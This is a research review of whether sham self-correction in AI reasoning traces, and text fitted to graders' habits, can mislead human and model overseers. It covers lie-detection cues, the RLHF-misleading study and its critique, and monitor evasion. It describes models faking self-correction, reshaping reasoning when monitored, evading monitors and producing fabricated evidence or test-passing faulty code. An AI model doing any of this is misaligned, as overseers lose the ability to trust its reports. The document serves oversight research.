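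OpenAI calls preserving the ability to monitor reasoning "a core goal" of its research program. That goal is easier to meet if models have little control over what they write in their reasoning. In a study of this control, OpenAI describes current reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but warns that safety evaluations could be too optimistic if a model can reshape its reasoning when it detects that it is being monitored.

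If models have little control over what they write in their reasoning, they are less likely to fake self-correction deliberately. To write sham checks only for graders who skim, a model has to adjust its reasoning to its audience. Training can reinforce sham checks even if the model lacks this control, because it changes the model's habits directly. Evidence that models struggle to follow instructions about their reasoning would therefore count against deliberate deception more than against a trained habit.

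The newest models may have more control. OpenAI's 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra found that models of this class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests that told them to. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning, and suggested that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

A model could also mislead an overseer without hidden messages. It could invent an obstacle, write "wait, this doesn't work" and abandon a working solution. An overseer who takes such a sentence as a sign of care could accept the change as an honest correction.

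## Human graders and text fitted to their habits of judgment

Human overseers, like language models, could take "wait, this doesn't work" as a sign of care. Psychologists have long studied which cues people use when they judge what others say or write. Most of this research measures only how much weight people give each cue. A few studies also use text fitted to its judges, either because researchers selected it to suit them, an algorithm trained a model to win their approval, or students wrote it for a good mark. Only these studies can show what happens to a cue when displaying it is rewarded.

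### Wrong cues or weak cues

People are poor at spotting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 24,483 judges, who correctly told lies from truths 54 percent of the time. They recognized 61 percent of the truths but only 47 percent of the lies. Judges might do badly because they rely on the wrong cues, or because lying changes people's behavior too little for any cue to help much.

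Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to decide between these explanations. They gathered 153 samples of speakers for which researchers had compared judges' verdicts with the speakers' behavior. They then compared the results with an earlier meta-analysis of how liars behave. The table gives some of the correlations. A positive number means the cue is associated with being judged a liar (utilization) or with lying (validity).

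| Cue | Utilization | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −0.59 | −0.02 |
| Seems ambivalent or inconsistent | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Gives a plausible account | −0.47 | −0.11 |
| Sounds uncertain | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Gives many details | −0.37 | −0.20 |
| Makes eye contact | −0.15 | 0.00 |

Judges usually leaned in the right direction. Across 57 cues, utilization and validity had a correlation of 0.59, and it was 0.72 in the 25 samples that measured both. When Hartwig and Bond combined several cues, they broke down achievement as

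0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

where 0.36 is how well the cues predicted lying, 0.63 is how well they predicted the verdicts, and 0.93 is G, the match between the two sets of weights. Perfect weights would raise achievement only from 0.21 to 0.23. If lying were as predictable as the criterion in an average judgment task (about 0.79), the same judges would reach 0.46. Weak cues therefore explain most of the failure.

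The value of 0.93 is inferred, because no single study measured all the parts. Hartwig and Bond divided the average achievement by the other two averages and assumed that C, the correlation between the residuals, was zero. With values of C typical of other judgment tasks, G would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Even then, weighting the cues better would help far less than having better cues.

Hartwig and Bond conclude that the way to improve lie detection is to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently, not to teach judges which cues to watch. Planting errors in reasoning traces serves the same purpose by making real and faked self-correction differ more.

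The judges also had little insight into their own habits. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, people named avoiding eye contact as a sign of lying more often than any other behavior, yet it influenced verdicts less than 30 other cues did. Language-model judges likewise seldom mention the labels that influence their verdicts.

Listeners are much more likely to disbelieve people who sound uncertain or contradict themselves, although neither cue is a strong sign of lying. If readers judged reasoning traces the same way, "wait" would make them trust the model less. But those listeners were looking for dishonesty, and a grader looking for care might welcome the same hesitation.

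### Machine-written text selected to seem human

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) measured cue utilization and validity for the same texts, then changed the texts to fit readers' habits of judgment. Across six experiments, 4,600 people read self-descriptions from job, dating and home-rental profiles and guessed whether a person or a GPT-3-generation language model had written each one.

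In the three main experiments, readers were right 50 to 52 percent of the time. Neither payment for accuracy (51.6 percent) nor immediate feedback (51.2 percent) helped. Yet the readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance, so they must have shared some habits. Jakesch and colleagues used regressions to find which features correlated with the readers' verdicts and which with the true source.

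| Feature of the text | Odds that readers called it machine-written | Odds that a machine wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 10.5% higher | 23% higher |
| Repetitive content | 8% higher | 47% higher |
| Grammatical problems | 5% higher | 15% lower |
| Long words, rare word pairs | Higher | Lower |
| First-person pronouns, family topics | Lower | No clear difference |

Readers gave too little weight to repetition, treated bad grammar as evidence for the wrong answer, and relied on family topics, which were uninformative. A rule that flagged a text if at least one in three raters found it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 percent of the time. Weighting the cues better would therefore have helped these readers, unlike the people judging lies, but even the best available cues were weak in both tasks.

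For three more experiments, the researchers trained classifiers to predict readers' judgments, then selected machine-written profiles that the classifiers predicted would seem human. Readers judged 65.7 percent of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.6 percent of ordinary machine-written profiles and 51.7 percent of human-written ones.

A reader given equal numbers of selected and human-written profiles would judge about 43 percent of them correctly, which is worse than guessing. Achievement, the correlation between the verdicts and the truth, would fall from about zero to −0.14. This could happen without any change in the readers' habits, because the texts are what changed.

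On new data, the regression and a language model predicted individual readers' verdicts with only about 58 percent accuracy. Selection could still work because the researchers needed only the profiles with the most favorable scores, as in best-of-n sampling.

The language models wrote many profiles, and the researchers chose among them. No model learned to please people or needed any intention to mislead them. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model itself. The cues in these experiments are also out of date. Nonsense, for example, is probably a much weaker sign of machine writing now than it was with these models.

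### Training a model to win human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a policy against a reward model. Wen and colleagues used two tasks:

- In question answering, a model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
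- In programming, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students with experience of Python had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could write and run their own tests.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 15 minutes of reading at an ordinary pace, so the evaluators had to rely partly on the model's argument.

For question answering, one reward model was trained on human ratings of similar arguments and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' responses. For programming, Wen and colleagues based the reward on the evaluators' habits. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the policy earned a reward for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The correlation between this reward and human verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as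 the 0.63 between evaluators. The correlation between true correctness and human verdicts was only 0.49.

Approval rose after training, by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The table gives the evaluators' results before and after.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
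| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems that both the original and the trained model got wrong. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's.

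Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for actual correctness. Accuracy improved, and the share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose much less. This suggests that the problem came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent than the original model's and used more convincing fabricated evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one pair of faulty programs, the trained model's passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests and the original model's passed 58.3 percent. Yet the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests, while the error in the original model's program was easy to see. Wen and colleagues did not measure self-correction markers.

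### A dispute about the training

The experiment became a standard example of models learning to mislead people, but its training setup had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it cut the passages to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the trained policy chose the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

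They then gave the policy and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the policy reason before it answered. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. Next, they shortened the policy's passages and withheld them from the reward model again, but kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the original policy couldn't improve, while the older model or the lack of reasoning may explain why it got worse.

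The programming results are less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique that includes a reply, Chandna and colleagues write that they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the effect.

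Wen and colleagues replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they had withheld the passage on purpose because people with little time can't check a long article either. But their paper hadn't explained this choice and had presented the training as standard.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's mistakes. Their critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but it doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models. When a policy can't find the right answer and its grader can't check it, persuasion is almost the only thing that training can improve. A person who grades a long proof by its tone is in much the same position as a reward model that isn't given the passage.

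### People reading a model's reasoning

Studies of visible reasoning measure how readers respond to a trace, but the models they use weren't trained on those readers' verdicts. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high school graduates to judge answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were meant to be too hard for the participants to solve. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each of the five groups had 25 people and saw different material with the answers. The values of d' are calculated from the published percentages.

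| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| R1's reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

In the table, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so the trace appears to have helped them tell the two apart. This doesn't support the abstract's conclusion that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The results for people who saw an argument for the answer fit that conclusion better, since they accepted more right and wrong answers alike.

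Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgments. Even if these were independent, the measured difference in wrong answers accepted could be off by about 14 points in either direction. A trace could therefore lead people to accept noticeably more wrong answers without this experiment detecting it.

Participants who found a trace helpful accepted 86.7 percent of the answers and were right 55.8 percent of the time. Those who didn't find it helpful accepted 35.6 percent and were right 66.7 percent of the time. Finding a trace helpful was thus a poor guide to whether the answer was right, although people may also have called a trace helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer.

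*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports a similar problem with flawed chains of reasoning. Readers' trust correlated positively with their agreement with the model's verdict (0.82) and negatively with their detection of errors (−0.45). Higher trust is therefore weak evidence that readers have checked anything. Several studies mainly measure impressions such as trust. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), for example, displaying a chatbot's "thinking" changed how empathetic and trustworthy it seemed to people discussing personal problems.

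The style of the reasoning can be part of the experimental treatment. For *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), the researchers had a language model condense Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning into three reasons for its decision, and told it to write as if it were "figuring things out in the moment" instead of explaining a decision already made. The increase in trust may partly come from this style, which raw traces don't necessarily share. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated R1's raw traces as harder to interpret than summaries, explanations written afterwards or traces generated by an algorithm.

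Evidence on how people respond to displayed doubt is indirect and mixed. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that inconsistencies in a response made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens made people agree with the model more often, without making them better at finding its errors. The interface adds these markings, so readers may treat them differently from a "wait" in the text.

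These experiments don't isolate the weight that people give to self-correction, because showing a trace instead of no trace also changes the amount of information, the length and the tone. Researchers would need to give people the same kind of test as language-model judges, with traces that differ only in an empty re-check.

In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) propose an evaluation comparing ordinary chat, chat with raw reasoning and their own workspace. They plan to report separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

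### Students graded on reflection

Teachers face a version of this problem in students' writing. Many university courses, especially in medicine and teaching, require students to write graded accounts of their own mistakes and what they learned from them. A student can earn credit for a convincing account of self-correction whether or not any took place.

Teachers who suspect students of presenting themselves too favorably often ask for honesty and treat self-criticism as a sign of it. McGarr and Ó Gallchóir (2020) argue in *The futile quest for honesty in reflective writing* that students can also use self-criticism to present themselves well. Admitting a fault makes a student look thoughtful to the grader, much as "wait, I made a mistake" can make a model look careful.

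Truykov (2023), in *Medical Students' Honesty in Summative Reflective Writing*, reviewed research on whether assessment makes students' reflective writing less genuine. Students in these studies tailored their reflections to the marking criteria. In an anonymous survey of 34 physiotherapy students, 68 percent said their graded reflections were at least 80 percent truthful.

The students adapted their writing to their graders, and some admitted it, which is evidence of intent that a reasoning trace can't provide. But the surveys rely on students' own accounts and don't compare the marks given to invented and honest reflections. Grading can also encourage genuine reflection, since some students report trying harder when a reflection counts towards their mark.
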